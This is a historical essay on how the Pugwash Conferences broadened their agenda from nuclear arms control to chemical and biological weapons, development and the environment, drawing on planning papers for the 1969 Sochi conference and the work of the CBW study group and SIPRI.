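# How the Pugwash Conferences widened their agenda from nuclear arms control to chemical and biological weapons, development and the environment

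## What Pugwash was set up to do, and the ways its agenda could widen

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash) are private meetings where scientists and other scholars discuss how to prevent war, above all nuclear war. The name also refers to the international network that holds the meetings. The first took place in July 1957 in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, Canada. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had run it until 1973.

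The Nobel committee gave Pugwash the Peace Prize for its work against nuclear arms. By then Pugwash had also spent decades on other subjects: chemical and biological weapons from 1959, the problems of developing countries from the mid-1960s, and energy and the environment from about 1969. Whether these additions kept the network going or weakened it depends partly on what the founders meant it to do.

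### The manifesto and the first meeting

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and radioactive dust fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Rotblat worked out from the fallout that the bomb had a final fission stage, which made it produce far more radioactive contamination than American officials had admitted. Rotblat (2001) recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that he shared his findings with the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who drafted a public warning and sent it to Albert Einstein. Einstein signed it days before he died. Nine other scientists added their names, and Russell read the text to journalists in London on 9 July 1955.

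*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) begins with a call for scientists to meet and appraise the perils that "weapons of mass destruction" had created, but Russell then wrote only about nuclear bombs. He argued that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, because fallout could spread much further than the blast. He thought a ban on the bombs would not be enough, because once war broke out both sides would start making them again, since a side that held back would lose. Governments therefore had to give up war itself. An agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would still lower tension and ease the fear of surprise attack, but Russell welcomed it "only as a first step".

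The conference took two years to arrange. The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956 but cancelled because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They then accepted the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's offer to pay for a meeting in Pugwash, his birthplace. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, the United States and China. About 70 per cent were physicists, and several had helped to build the first atomic bombs.

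Their agenda had three items: the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, the international control of nuclear energy, and the responsibility of scientists. Rotblat and his colleagues thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. It ended in broad agreement, and the participants decided to continue the meetings.

### How Pugwash worked

The participants left the next steps to a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. The committee grew to nine in 1958 and became the Pugwash Council in 1975. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), it chose the place, topics and participants of each annual conference. A new subject therefore needed the support of only a handful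 of people, as there was no formal membership to vote on it. Anyone who had attended a conference counted as a "Pugwashite" but was not guaranteed another invitation. Rotblat wrote in 2001 that Pugwash still had no written constitution. It has since adopted a charter, under which there is still no formal membership (Pugwash, 2026).

The committee's first argument, in December 1957, was about what sort of meeting to hold. Rabinowitch wanted meetings at which scientists would clarify their own thinking and study the social effects of scientific progress. Leo Szilard, a physicist who attended without being on the committee, wanted smaller ones on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. The committee settled on both. Rabinowitch's kind became the annual conference and Szilard's the small workshop. The conferences had more room to widen their agenda than the workshops did, because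 almost any subject can fall under the social effects of science.

Other working parts followed:

- **National groups** are each country's own Pugwash committee. They propose participants, raise money and host meetings. There were ten by 1962, and scientists formed another twelve by 1967.
- **Working groups** became a regular part of the annual conference in 1961. Each one discusses a single subject for a few days and reports to the plenary session.
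- **Symposia** are smaller meetings on one subject, which a national group organises between conferences. The Austrian group, as Broda recalled, hosted one in 1979 on how armaments affect development in the Third World.
- **Study groups** are standing teams that stay with a subject for years. The first ones, in 1964, took up European security, biological weapons, East-West integration and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science. They also met between conferences: Pugwash (1967) announced a May meeting of the biological warfare group, four months before that year's annual conference.

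The commitment needed to take up a new subject therefore varied. A working group might last a few days and never meet again, whereas a study group needed people who would keep coming back. A working group's report represented only the views of those who attended, as Pugwash (1981) reminded readers of its newsletter, and only the Council or its Executive Committee made official statements. This probably made it easier to let new subjects in.

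Participants attended as individuals, representing, in Rotblat's words, "nobody but ourselves", and the press was kept out. Both rules were meant to help people speak more freely. Participants from some countries were less independent than others. Kraft and colleagues report that officials in China and Czechoslovakia vetted their participants, gave them instructions and questioned them when they came home.

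The founders expected ideas to reach governments mainly through the participants, many of whom advised ministers or held senior posts in national academies. British Pugwash (2025) gives the example of the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, he argued that his country should have defences against ballistic missiles. He later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year, and he publicly opposed such defences at the Sochi conference of 1969, a month before the American-Soviet arms talks began. His example illustrates how the founders expected influence to work and why the choice of participants mattered so much, but one man's change of mind does not show that Pugwash changed Soviet policy.

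The Continuing Committee also sent proceedings and a quarterly newsletter to heads of state, among others. When participants could not agree on Vietnam after a long debate at Venice in April 1965, the conference asked them to pass on the different opinions to their governments (Pugwash, 1965).

### Three kinds of widening

Widening here means adding a subject outside the original concern with nuclear war. Pugwash did this in three ways, which the founding texts support to very different degrees.

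**Other weapons of mass destruction.** The manifesto's opening phrase plainly covers chemical and biological weapons, even though Russell went on to discuss only the bomb. Much of the work also resembles nuclear arms control, since it concerns treaties, inspection and what a weapon would do to people. But physicists know little about nerve gas or anthrax, so Pugwash had to bring in chemists and biologists.

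Pugwash's agenda could widen to the supposed causes of war, mainly the gap between rich and poor countries. The signatories of the manifesto asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully, so anything that leads to war falls indirectly within their aim. They did not mention poverty, but the participants in the third conference did, in the Vienna Declaration of September 1958. The participants called the very low standard of living in underdeveloped countries a source of international tension, and they argued that industrialising those countries would reduce the sources of conflict between the industrial powers. Russell (1959) sent the declaration to thousands of scientists on the committee's behalf.

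The argument depends mostly on that last step, and the declaration contains no evidence for it. If poverty in Africa or Asia does little to raise the risk of war between the great powers, then work on development may be worth doing but is not a way of preventing nuclear war. The participants had a second, independent reason, which was that scientists who work together in any field help to build trust between their countries. That would justify nearly any subject on which East and West could cooperate. But they advised the committee to concentrate on international tension, mutual security, the elimination of war, nuclear control and disarmament, and the role of the scientist in a peaceful world, with the needs of underdeveloped nations as a related matter.

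The manifesto gives the least support for adding pollution and energy to the agenda, since it mentions the environment only as something that fallout poisons. Russell did not present the bomb as the first example of a wider set of dangers to the species, though the text can be read that way. The third item on the 1957 agenda, the responsibility of scientists, is a better justification, as is the name "Science and World Affairs", which rules out very little. A list of participants from Pugwash (1958) still has the narrower heading "Third Pugwash Conference of Nuclear Scientists".

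Conference papers make the order in which Pugwash took up its subjects fairly clear. The two known themes from 1958 both concern danger. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, by Kraft and Sachse, gives one, and *The Third Pugwash Conference* (1958), by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the other. A year later, Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues signed a statement on chemical and biological warfare in *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists* (1959).

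The evidence for the 1960s consists of a Pugwash statement from Udaipur, an agenda printed some months before the Addis Ababa conference (Pugwash, 1965), and planning papers that survive alongside a memorandum by the American physicist Bernard Feld (1969). An agenda or proposal shows what organisers had in mind, which may differ from what people discussed. Conference titles can also mislead. One included development (Pugwash, 1976), and another was too vague to indicate the subject (Pugwash, 1977). Yet the 1977 agenda began with nuclear arms control, followed by the control of other arms.

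| Year | Conference | Title, theme or subject | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2nd, Lac Beauport | Theme beginning "The Dangers of the Present Situation" | Starting point |
| 1958 | 3rd, Kitzbühel and Vienna | "The Dangers of the Atomic Age and What Scientists Can Do About Them" | Starting point |
| 1959 | 5th, Pugwash | Statement on biological and chemical warfare | Other weapons |
| 1964 | 12th, Udaipur | Statement includes science and technology in developing nations | Causes of war |
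| 1965–66 | 15th, Addis Ababa | Agenda on education and research in developing countries | Causes of war |
| 1969 | 19th, Sochi | Proposed topics include pollution, fuel exhaustion and energy | Other global dangers |
| 1976 | 26th, Mühlhausen | "Disarmament, Security and Development" | Development tied to arms |
| 1977 | 27th, Munich | "Peace and Security in a Changing World" | Broad title, with nuclear arms first on the agenda |

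In 1958 the participants argued that poverty led to international tension. By the late 1970s the argument about development had partly reversed, and a workshop in Baden, Austria, considered what the arms race and disarmament meant for development (Pugwash, 1979).

### The two claims

One view is that a broad agenda helps a network survive. Public fear of nuclear war comes and goes, and when it fades, a group with a single subject loses participants, hosts and donors. Other subjects give people a reason to keep meeting, so that the contacts still exist when the danger returns. The participants of 1958 came close to saying this when they advised the committee that "the meetings are as important as the subjects of the meetings".

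The opposing view is that a wider agenda would weaken Pugwash's influence. An annual conference has a limited number of days and seats, and a small committee can prepare only a limited number of subjects well. If the seats go to people with no access to defence ministries, officials will lose interest, and Pugwash will keep its numbers but lose the influence it was created to have.

The newsletter report on Venice offers evidence for and against a wider agenda. According to the report, the long argument over Vietnam was "perhaps to the detriment" of progress on other problems. This is an early form of the worry that adding subjects would dilute the work, although Vietnam was a war in progress and not one of the new subjects. The working groups on scientific cooperation found hardly anything to disagree about. Supporters of a wider agenda can argue that easy subjects keep East and West on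 good terms, while sceptics can reply that these subjects were easy because little was at stake.

If breadth sustains a network, then attendance, meetings and the number of active national groups should not fall in quiet years, and newcomers should be there because of the new subjects. Steady numbers alone would prove little, since national academies might have kept paying out of habit. Evidence that people who came for biology or development later helped with nuclear work would be much stronger.

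If a broader agenda dilutes Pugwash's nuclear work, nuclear sessions should get less time or weaker participants as other subjects grow, well-connected advisers should drop out, and governments should turn to narrower groups. Even then, Pugwash could have lost influence to other unofficial channels between East and West, whatever was on its agenda. Pugwash (2003) notes in *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the history it supplied for the Nobel Prize website, that many more of these channels opened after its first two decades. Comparing the new subjects with each other helps test the dilution explanation, because if breadth itself does the harm, adding chemical and biological weapons should have done some of it too.

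Both claims could be true at once, with numbers holding up while influence fell.

### When were the quiet years?

Testing the first claim requires dates for the nuclear lulls, the periods when nuclear danger drew little public or official attention. The usual candidates are the years after the partial test ban of 1963, the détente of the 1970s (the easing of tension between the superpowers, which ended with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979), and the years after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

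None of these periods has clear boundaries. Kraft and Sachse (2020) point out in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that some historians date the start of détente in Europe to the early 1960s and others to the end of the decade, and that relations between the superpowers followed a different timetable. The 1990s were not uniformly quiet, given the worry over Soviet nuclear material and the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998.

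A bigger difficulty is that official arms control work does not rise and fall with public attention. Diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1963 and 1968, and American and Soviet delegations bargained over missiles through most of the 1970s. Even if ordinary people may have stopped worrying in those years, a network that worked through the negotiators' advisers ought to have been in demand. Kraft and Sachse raise the possibility that the treaties of the 1960s weakened Pugwash, but leave it for future research.

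The Vienna Declaration, which included a passage on poverty, dates from 1958, and the conference on chemical and biological weapons met in 1959, four years before the test ban. Pugwash therefore began to widen its agenda before concern about nuclear war had faded, though these dates don't explain what kept the newer subjects on the agenda.

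## How a new subject got on to the agenda: the Sochi conference of 1969

Pugwash drew up a new agenda for each annual conference, so a subject included one year could be dropped the next. The planning papers for the 19th conference, held in October 1969 at Sochi on the Black Sea, show how this happened. Bernard Feld, who chaired the US Pugwash committee at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, sent his colleagues each version of the agenda. Feld's memoranda survive among the papers of Eugene Rabinowitch, who sat on the Continuing Committee from 1957 to 1973, according to the M.E. Grenander Department of Special Collections & Archives' *Rabinowitch, Eugene I.; Papers* (2025).

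### Four versions of one agenda

Feld (1969) sent out his own list, *Proposals for Sochi agenda*, on 3 February, before a planning meeting in Moscow. It had five headings: disarmament, ways of settling international disputes, international cooperation to reduce tension, the sharing of technology with developing countries, and the quality of the environment. He listed air and water pollution, the depletion of natural resources and weather modification under the environment heading, and proposed new international machinery to control the side-effects of technology. Chemical and biological weapons (CBW) appeared in a single line at the end of the disarmament section. Feld asked his colleagues which items should have priority.

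The Executive Committee, a smaller body within the Continuing Committee, met in Moscow on 26 and 27 February and divided the subjects among five working groups. Current wars, European security and nuclear weapons each had a group. Another group covered non-nuclear disarmament, with CBW as one of its five items, and the last covered science and development. The Executive Committee gave the environment no group and left it to the closing plenary session, where participants were to discuss future symposia and "in particular" one on environmental quality.

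The full Continuing Committee revised this programme at Mariánské Lázně, in Czechoslovakia, on 20 and 21 May. It gave the first afternoon to talks on missile defence, and so moved a report on an energy symposium from the opening day to the fourth. It also dropped the biological weapons study group's report to the plenary. The closing session was now about future symposia in general, and the environment was no longer on the programme. Under development, the committee added an item on power supplies for developing countries.

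| Subject | Feld's list, 3 February | Moscow draft, late February | Programme of late May | Conference, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | First part of the disarmament head | Own working group | Own working group, plus a plenary session on missile defence | Own working group |
| CBW | Last part of the disarmament head | One item in a working group, plus a plenary report | One item in a working group | Own working group |
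| Development | Fourth head | Own working group | Own working group, with power supplies added | Own working group |
| Environment | Fifth head | Closing session on future symposia | Not named | No group; pollution came up under European security |

CBW got its own working group some time between late May and October. Feld gave no reason in his memoranda. The CBW study group may have asked for it, since its members met in Mariánské Lázně from 22 to 24 May, just after the Continuing Committee had settled on a single item. They had a United Nations report on the effects of these weapons to discuss, written by experts from 14 countries, as well as technical reports from the World Health Organization and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

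Chemical and biological weapons replaced conventional weapons on the agenda. The May programme had allowed for conventional arms, but the Continuing Committee's statement on the conference has no section on them. The nuclear group kept all its topics and took over one from the non-nuclear group, the responsibility of scientists for new weapons.

It is less clear why the environment did not stay on the agenda. The organisers of the April energy symposium in London had already put pollution and the exhaustion of natural fuels on their draft agenda, and the Executive Committee may have thought that was enough for one year. At Sochi the European security group suggested joint action on cross-border water pollution, but only as one example of how East and West could cooperate.

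### Who could push a subject, and who could block it

Formally, the Continuing Committee decided the agenda. It had grown to 23 members by about 1973, according to *Pugwashin toiminnasta*, a Finnish account of the network. But the national groups had a say in who took part, which gave them some influence over the agenda too, and a group that offered to host a meeting had more influence.

The Czechoslovak group is the clearest example. Soviet-led troops had invaded the country in August 1968. The following spring, its scientists were preparing a May symposium at Mariánské Lázně on the role of scientists in national and world affairs. Feld reported that they wanted to use it to demonstrate their independence, and that they had brought in Jiří Hájek, who had been foreign minister during the reforms of 1968. Feld thought the Americans should support them even if the symposium turned out second-rate.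 At a meeting in Moscow, the Executive Committee gave the symposium's subject the first plenary session at Sochi, largely because other members wanted to help the Czechoslovak group.

The same group also removed Czechoslovakia from the agenda. The Moscow draft had listed it under European security, with the contents to be decided later, and the May programme kept it as "Czechoslovakia and European Security". At Sochi the Czechoslovak committee asked for the item to be deleted, and the working group agreed unanimously. It would have been awkward for anyone else to insist on keeping it after that request. Kraft and colleagues found that Czechoslovak officials gave their participants instructions, so the request may have come from the government. Participants still raised the invasion under other items and disagreed sharply about it.

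Under the Moscow plan, the Soviet hosts had the largest delegation, with 20 places to the Americans' 15. The Soviet Academy paid for participants' stay, and Mikhail Millionshchikov guaranteed visas for everyone who applied in time. His promise mattered because a host could have kept people out by delaying their papers. Feld did not record any Soviet objection to the environment or development as subjects, and there is no good reason to blame the hosts for what happened to the environment as a topic.

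Even the US committee had to work around a gap in the agenda. In July the American participants noticed that China was "notably omitted" from it. They decided to raise the subject under other headings, in their papers and in informal conversation, and to suggest that Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general, invite China specialists from other countries.

The Nigerian civil war was on the agenda, but a useful discussion needed people from both sides. The US committee paid for two scientists from Biafra, the breakaway region, and one from Nigeria to attend. The Continuing Committee later wrote that having both sides present had made the exchange more fruitful.

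Scientists from developing countries were in a weak position. Pugwash acknowledged in its May 1970 prospectus for a symposium at Stanford University that they had urged it "on many occasions" to pay more attention to development. But most of the developing countries on the Moscow list had one place each, and Feld had to ask the Americans whether they could raise travel money for participants from Argentina, Ceylon and Nigeria. The scientists' formal standing improved a little in May, when the Continuing Committee co-opted Carlos Varsavsky, an Argentine, to fill a vacancy for Latin America.

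They also had an ally in Rabinowitch. Feld's agenda for a US committee meeting in March lists Rabinowitch as responsible for plans for an American symposium on development, seven months before the working group at Sochi asked the US group to hold one. The request therefore did not arise solely from discussion at the conference, since at least one of the Americans assigned to the development group had been planning such a symposium since the spring.

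### Where the senior arms controllers went

If development weakened Pugwash's nuclear work, one way would be to draw weapons specialists into other discussions. The American assignments give little sign of this. In his July memorandum Feld suggested a working group for each of the 15 Americans then expected at Sochi:

- **Nuclear and non-nuclear disarmament:** seven people, whom he did not divide between the two groups. They included Jerome Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky, both former science advisers to American presidents, and the physicists Richard Garwin and Herbert York.
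- **Current wars:** three, including Feld himself.
- **European security:** two.
- **Development:** Rabinowitch, the oceanographer Roger Revelle, and Carl Djerassi, a chemist who had helped to create the contraceptive pill.

When Feld first drew up the assignments in May, none of the seven weapons specialists had development even as a second choice. Seven of the twelve proposed papers were for the two disarmament groups, and only one of those seven papers was about chemical and biological weapons.

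Adding development left fewer American places for the nuclear side, because the US had a fixed number and three went to people who would not be discussing weapons. The US committee seems to have planned from the start to fill two kinds of place. Its March list of candidates has two columns, headed only A and B. Most of the people under A were weapons and arms control advisers, while B includes Djerassi, Revelle, the nutritionist Jean Mayer and others who worked mainly on other subjects.

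By October the larger loss came from specialists not attending. Of the seven, only Garwin, York and George Rathjens are on the final list of participants. The other four were Wiesner, Kistiakowsky, Marvin Goldberger and Franklin Long, who was supposed to organise the session on missile defence. All three Americans assigned to development attended.

These absences are weak evidence that a wide agenda drove away well-connected advisers, as its critics would predict. The conference had a strong nuclear programme and met three weeks before American-Soviet talks on strategic arms were to open, and Feld did not record why the men stayed away. Jack Ruina, another weapons specialist, joined the delegation after July.

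### Eaton's question and the development group's answer

At the first plenary session, Rotblat raised a question from a letter by Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who had paid for the 1957 meeting. Eaton, who was at Sochi, asked whether it was time to "reaffirm the original goals of the founders". He thought the conference was the perfect occasion for a declaration that would win over "the silent but concerned majority of the world".

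In the passages of the letter that the development group quoted, Eaton asked Pugwash, which did most of its work in private, to address the public. He did not protest against the new subjects in those passages. The organisers had already taken a small step towards what he wanted by admitting eight science writers, on condition that they kept the working groups off the record and did not attribute positions to anyone.

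The nuclear group was less hopeful about the public than Eaton was. The arms race was speeding up and official negotiations were about to begin, but the group's members saw "considerable and unwarranted complacency" about the military situation, among officials as well as ordinary people. They attributed this partly to successes such as the test ban of 1963, but mainly to the fact that nobody had used a nuclear weapon for more than two decades.

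The group also worried that its discussions of strategic arms might be "very alien" to younger people and to people in developing countries, so it proposed inviting students and other young people to future meetings.

The development group used Eaton's question to propose changing the goals. It wrote that Pugwash, in reaffirming them, should add that it was deeply concerned with development and would give the subject a significant part of its effort, because the growing gap between rich and poor countries was "as much a threat to peace as the arms race". The group wanted every future conference to include at least one working group on development, and wanted the organisers to be told this. It admitted that earlier work had suffered from poor preparation and a lack of continuity, and named four people to prepare the next agenda, including Varsavsky and the Soviet biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt.

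The Continuing Committee agreed with both sides. In its statement, it stressed the importance of reaffirming the goals of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* and recorded a need to expand them to cover later problems, particularly those of developing nations. It also reported the comparison with the arms race as the belief of the group concerned.

But the committee did not repeat the demand for a permanent working group. It mentioned only recommendations "tending to ensure the continuity" of the work, and the shortened group report it attached omits the demand. So the development group got a statement of principle, while the committee remained free to choose each year's subjects. The committee also did not say what should get less time if development got more.

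### Was poverty as great a threat to peace as the arms race?

The development group needed to show that the gap between rich and poor countries makes war more likely, and that it does so about as much as the arms race does. Its report contains no argument for either claim.

The group compared farm output with military spending. The non-communist developing countries that were short of food had 1.2 billion inhabitants and produced about $60 billion of agricultural goods in 1967. American and Soviet military spending together came to far more than $100 billion. The group called this a "tragic irony". The comparison supports the claim that the arms race takes resources away from people who need them, but it does not show whether poverty leads to war. The Continuing Committee left the comparison out of the shortened report and kept only the complaint that developing countries were themselves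 spending too much on arms.

Pugwash made the argument more fully in the prospectus for the Stanford symposium. It traced "twin threats" to the scientific revolution: the contest between East and West, and the widening split between the technologically developed and underdeveloped worlds. Science had given the great powers their weapons. In the poor countries, basic medicine had made populations grow quickly, while modern communications had raised expectations of how people might live. According to the prospectus, the combination made the situation of these countries "untenable".

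This explains why poor countries might become unstable, but not how that instability would lead to war. An unstable country might collapse, fight its neighbour, or draw in the superpowers on opposite sides. Only the last would make development a way of preventing the kind of war that Pugwash was set up to prevent. The prospectus does say that politically driven aid leads to competition between the advanced countries, but it presents this as an obstacle to development and does not connect it with war. It also speaks of a danger to the "peace and viability of mankind", but those are different things, since a famine can threaten a great many lives without threatening peace.

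The development group claimed that the gap was as dangerous as the arms race, but it did not cite the wars in Vietnam, Nigeria or the Middle East, which might have supported its claim. The working group on current wars discussed all three during the same days, and the Continuing Committee warned that such conflicts could escalate into a global war. The remedies that the working group on current wars proposed were political and military: troop withdrawals, cease-fires, a coalition government in South Vietnam and the implementation of a Security Council resolution. In Nigeria, where hunger and war were most closely connected, it discussed starvation as a result of the fighting. This does not prove that poverty played no part in starting these wars.

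The members' choice of problems suggests that they were not really guided by the aim of preventing war. They concentrated on food, population growth and water because these were "of extreme interest" to developing countries, and they discussed protein deficiency in children and the approval of trials of new contraceptives. If they had been looking for causes of war, they might have started with rivers that hostile states share, or with countries where both superpowers were arming clients. The problems they chose were serious, and scientists could reasonably feel a duty to work on them whether or not they caused wars.

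The group made a more convincing argument, though only in passing, when it discussed water. Many international agencies were already working on the subject, but experts at a private meeting could speak more frankly than officials. The Stanford prospectus made the same argument about development generally, and added that Pugwash had experience bringing together scientists from East and West. These points give a reason for Pugwash in particular to do the work. The claim about war does not, because even if poverty were as dangerous as the arms race, a network built around physicists and arms control might not be the right one to deal with it.

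### What the development group got in 1970

The US group hosted the next conference, in Wisconsin in September 1970, and the Continuing Committee elected Rabinowitch its president. In November 1969 Feld told American participants that the organisers planned five working groups: international security, disarmament, new military technology, international cooperation and its institutions, and the technological aspects of development. Development therefore kept a working group for at least one more year.

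The symposium it had asked for was also being planned. By May 1970 the organisers had provisionally scheduled it at Stanford for 1 to 4 September, the week before the conference. They intended to bring together about 20 scientists from developed countries and as many from developing ones, a far more equal balance than Pugwash planned for Sochi. The participants from developing countries were to speak first, describing the main problems in their own countries and the help they wanted from scientists elsewhere.

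Development appeared less consistently in conference titles. The University at Albany's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, 1957-1972* includes the word in the titles for 1968 and 1969 but not 1970, although the subject had a working group that year. The word returned in 1971, when Pugwash met at Sinaia in Romania to discuss "Problems of World Security, Environment and Development". The environment, which had disappeared from the Sochi programme in May 1969, was now in a conference title.

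## Chemical and biological weapons: a standing study group with a treaty to work towards

The development group at Sochi complained that its work suffered from poor preparation and a lack of continuity. The scientists who worked on chemical and biological weapons (CBW) had dealt with that problem five years earlier by persuading Pugwash to set up a standing study group. With one break in the early 1970s, the group and its successors kept meeting into the late 1990s. In that time, governments concluded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

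The British chemist Julian Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, traced Pugwash's part in both. He was also a participant who had worked with the group since about 1968, and several of the people he credits commented on his drafts. He used published records where he could, but Pugwash forbids disclosing who said what without the speaker's consent, and governments had hardly begun to open their files on chemical and biological weapons. He called his conclusions about influence "tentative and provisional".

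Papers from the time or another organisation's records confirm some of his claims. Others are plausible, because Pugwash scientists reached the right officials at the right time, but he does not show that the officials acted on what they heard. Some claims are supported only by his own account.

### From one conference to a study group

Several speakers at the third conference, in 1958, warned about chemical and biological weapons, and the Continuing Committee called a special meeting on them. Cyrus Eaton paid for it, and 26 people met in the village of Pugwash in August 1959. According to Perry Robinson, this was the first time since the Cold War began that scientists from East and West who knew the relevant fields had met to discuss these weapons.

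Two of them came from public health. Martin Kaplan, an American microbiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO), helped plan the conference and then led the work for almost forty years. Brock Chisholm had headed WHO during the Korean War, when China and North Korea accused the United Nations forces of germ warfare. He offered WHO's help with an investigation, but WHO never carried one out. Perry Robinson believes that Pugwash first took up the subject because there was no way to investigate such charges.

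The conference made new information public. Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist with long experience of his country's chemical warfare work, gave an estimate of the toxicity of a new class of nerve agents. Western governments still kept even the identity of those chemicals secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimates for about another 20 years.

In the statement that Thibault and colleagues signed, the participants warned that any nation might produce these weapons, whether or not it had nuclear ones. They thought inspection would be "incomparably more difficult" than for atomic weapons, so they recommended measures that did not depend on it. They wanted every country to join the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of CBW but not their possession, and they wanted states that had kept a right to retaliate in kind to give it up. They also called on governments to end secrecy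 in microbiology, toxicology and related research. The participants did not ask Pugwash to continue the work, and nobody gave another formal paper on the subject at a conference until 1963.

Two Czechoslovak scientists, Ivan Málek and Karel Raška, presented that paper at Dubrovnik. They argued that biological weapons were easier to obtain than nuclear ones and extremely hard to defend against. During the same conference, Kaplan, Málek, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and a few others talked on the beach about an existing control system. Inspectors from the Western European Union, a defence alliance, were visiting laboratories in its mainland member countries, partly to reassure West Germany's neighbours. The group wanted to try something similar in a few Western, Eastern and non-aligned countries.

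The organisers of the Karlovy Vary conference, held a year later in September 1964, added an unplanned working group on biological weapons because several specialists happened to be there. Sixteen of the 74 participants joined it. They asked for a study group of six to eight members to work out an inspection scheme, and the Continuing Committee agreed.

Perry Robinson thinks the committee agreed partly because so many countries could make biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union might settle nuclear questions between themselves, and some of their scientists had already begun private talks, but they could not settle the question of biological weapons alone. He also thinks the biologists needed a forum that physicists did not dominate. In his view, physicists treated arms control as a mechanism for balancing two sides, which suited neither living organisms nor a large number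 of possible producers.

Some evidence supports this. In 1962 a Pugwash working group in Cambridge agreed that the procedures for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for chemical and biological ones. The 1959 participants, most of whom knew far more about the subject, had concluded the opposite. The Cambridge report is evidence of the problem, but Perry Robinson is inferring that it influenced the 1964 decision, which was made several years before he joined.

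Members' papers for the Venice conference in April 1965, summarised in the Pugwash Newsletter (1965), show how different the problem was from counting missiles. Kaplan pointed out that much microbiological research could serve either attack or defence, so he advised inspectors to start with less sensitive work such as vaccine production. Carl-Göran Hedén, a Swedish microbiologist, proposed that each country send everything its laboratories published to a central agency, which could look for signs of weapons work. But he worried that the agency might increase tension and help spread the knowledge it collected. The French scientist Herbert Marcovich, by contrast, thought biological weapons would be easier to control than nuclear or conventional ones, because they were probably not yet good enough for armies to want them.

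### How the study group worked

A steering committee chose the study group's subjects and participants. It linked the Pugwash leadership, which controlled invitations, with specialists who knew which questions were worth studying. It also drafted Pugwash's public statements on CBW. Kaplan was its central figure throughout. Perry Robinson admits that the committee's judgement varied and that at times it "might just as well have left everything to chance".

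The committee organised a series of small workshops, where members discussed each other's research and regularly met government officials. Between workshops, some members researched policy questions, such as how to inspect a laboratory. This research was the hardest part for Pugwash, which had little money and no laboratories of its own, so the group relied on institutes willing to lend staff and facilities.

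Perry Robinson's attendance records show how the work grew. The averages in the last column follow from his figures.

| Study group | Period | Meetings | People | Countries | Average attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1964–69 | 7 | 64 | 16 | 18 |
| Chemical weapons | 1974–92 | 25 | 312 | 38 | 30 |
| Implementation of the two conventions | 1993–97 | 8 | 177 | 37 | 44 |

The study group reported to the annual conferences, as it did in 1966 alongside the working groups (Pugwash Newsletter, 1966), but the conferences seldom spent much time on CBW themselves. Perry Robinson lists nine conferences that emphasised CBW between 1959 and 1997, with none between 1965 and 1984. His list is incomplete, since it omits Sochi, where CBW had a working group. Even so, the study group clearly did most of its work elsewhere, so adding CBW took little time from nuclear weapons at the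 annual conferences.

### Handing the research to SIPRI

Sweden was planning a peace research institute to mark 150 years of peace, and the working group at Karlovy Vary suggested that the institute might pay for the inspection study. The Swedish authorities had asked several outside bodies, including Pugwash, what the institute should do. It opened in July 1966 as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), with money from the Swedish Parliament. Pugwash helped to find members for its governing board and to recruit its staff. Its first director, the British economist Robert Neild, had taken part in Pugwash.

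Biological weapons became one of SIPRI's first three large projects. In the preface to SIPRI's *Technical Aspects of Early Warning and Verification* (1975), Frank Barnaby, Neild's successor, traced the project to the microbiologists who began meeting under Pugwash in 1964. He explained that the subject needed more than "occasional gatherings of people who were busy with other work".

SIPRI could pay people to do the research full-time. About 90 people from 19 countries contributed over five years, and the institute published six volumes between 1971 and 1975. Neild's team wrote mainly for governments that could not afford to do such research. They imagined their reader as a technical adviser to the Egyptian delegation at the disarmament talks in Geneva.

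SIPRI also arranged for scientists to work together on detecting microbes quickly. Konstantin Sinyak came from the Soviet Union to a laboratory in Stockholm, and Åke Ljunggren went from Sweden to one in Prague. The study group had hoped that open, joint research would give governments less reason to do this work in secret military laboratories.

Before the books came out, SIPRI sent drafts of parts of the study to the UN Secretary-General's expert group in February 1969, and negotiators in Geneva received a provisional edition. Barnaby's preface confirms that the UN experts received the drafts. It is plausible that both groups learned from them, but Perry Robinson does not identify anything in the 1972 convention that came from SIPRI's text.

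Pugwash gave up control of the work in return for these resources. In October 1965 the study group recommended that SIPRI take over its work. A year later its members reconsidered and wanted to keep a direct link with the Continuing Committee, because the work had political aims. They also expected to review SIPRI's interim reports. Once SIPRI was well established, it did not want to be supervised. By 1970 so many of the group's members were working with SIPRI that there seemed little point in meeting separately, and it stopped meeting. The group had no successor until SIPRI began to turn to other subjects.

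### Could inspectors find a secret biological weapon?

The participants of 1959 had doubted that anyone could inspect for biological weapons. The study group wanted to test whether inspectors could detect military-scale production of biological agents in laboratories and factories that were not secret. Pugwash began with four laboratories, in Stockholm, Copenhagen, Vienna and Prague, and SIPRI ran a larger trial in 1968 and the first half of 1969.

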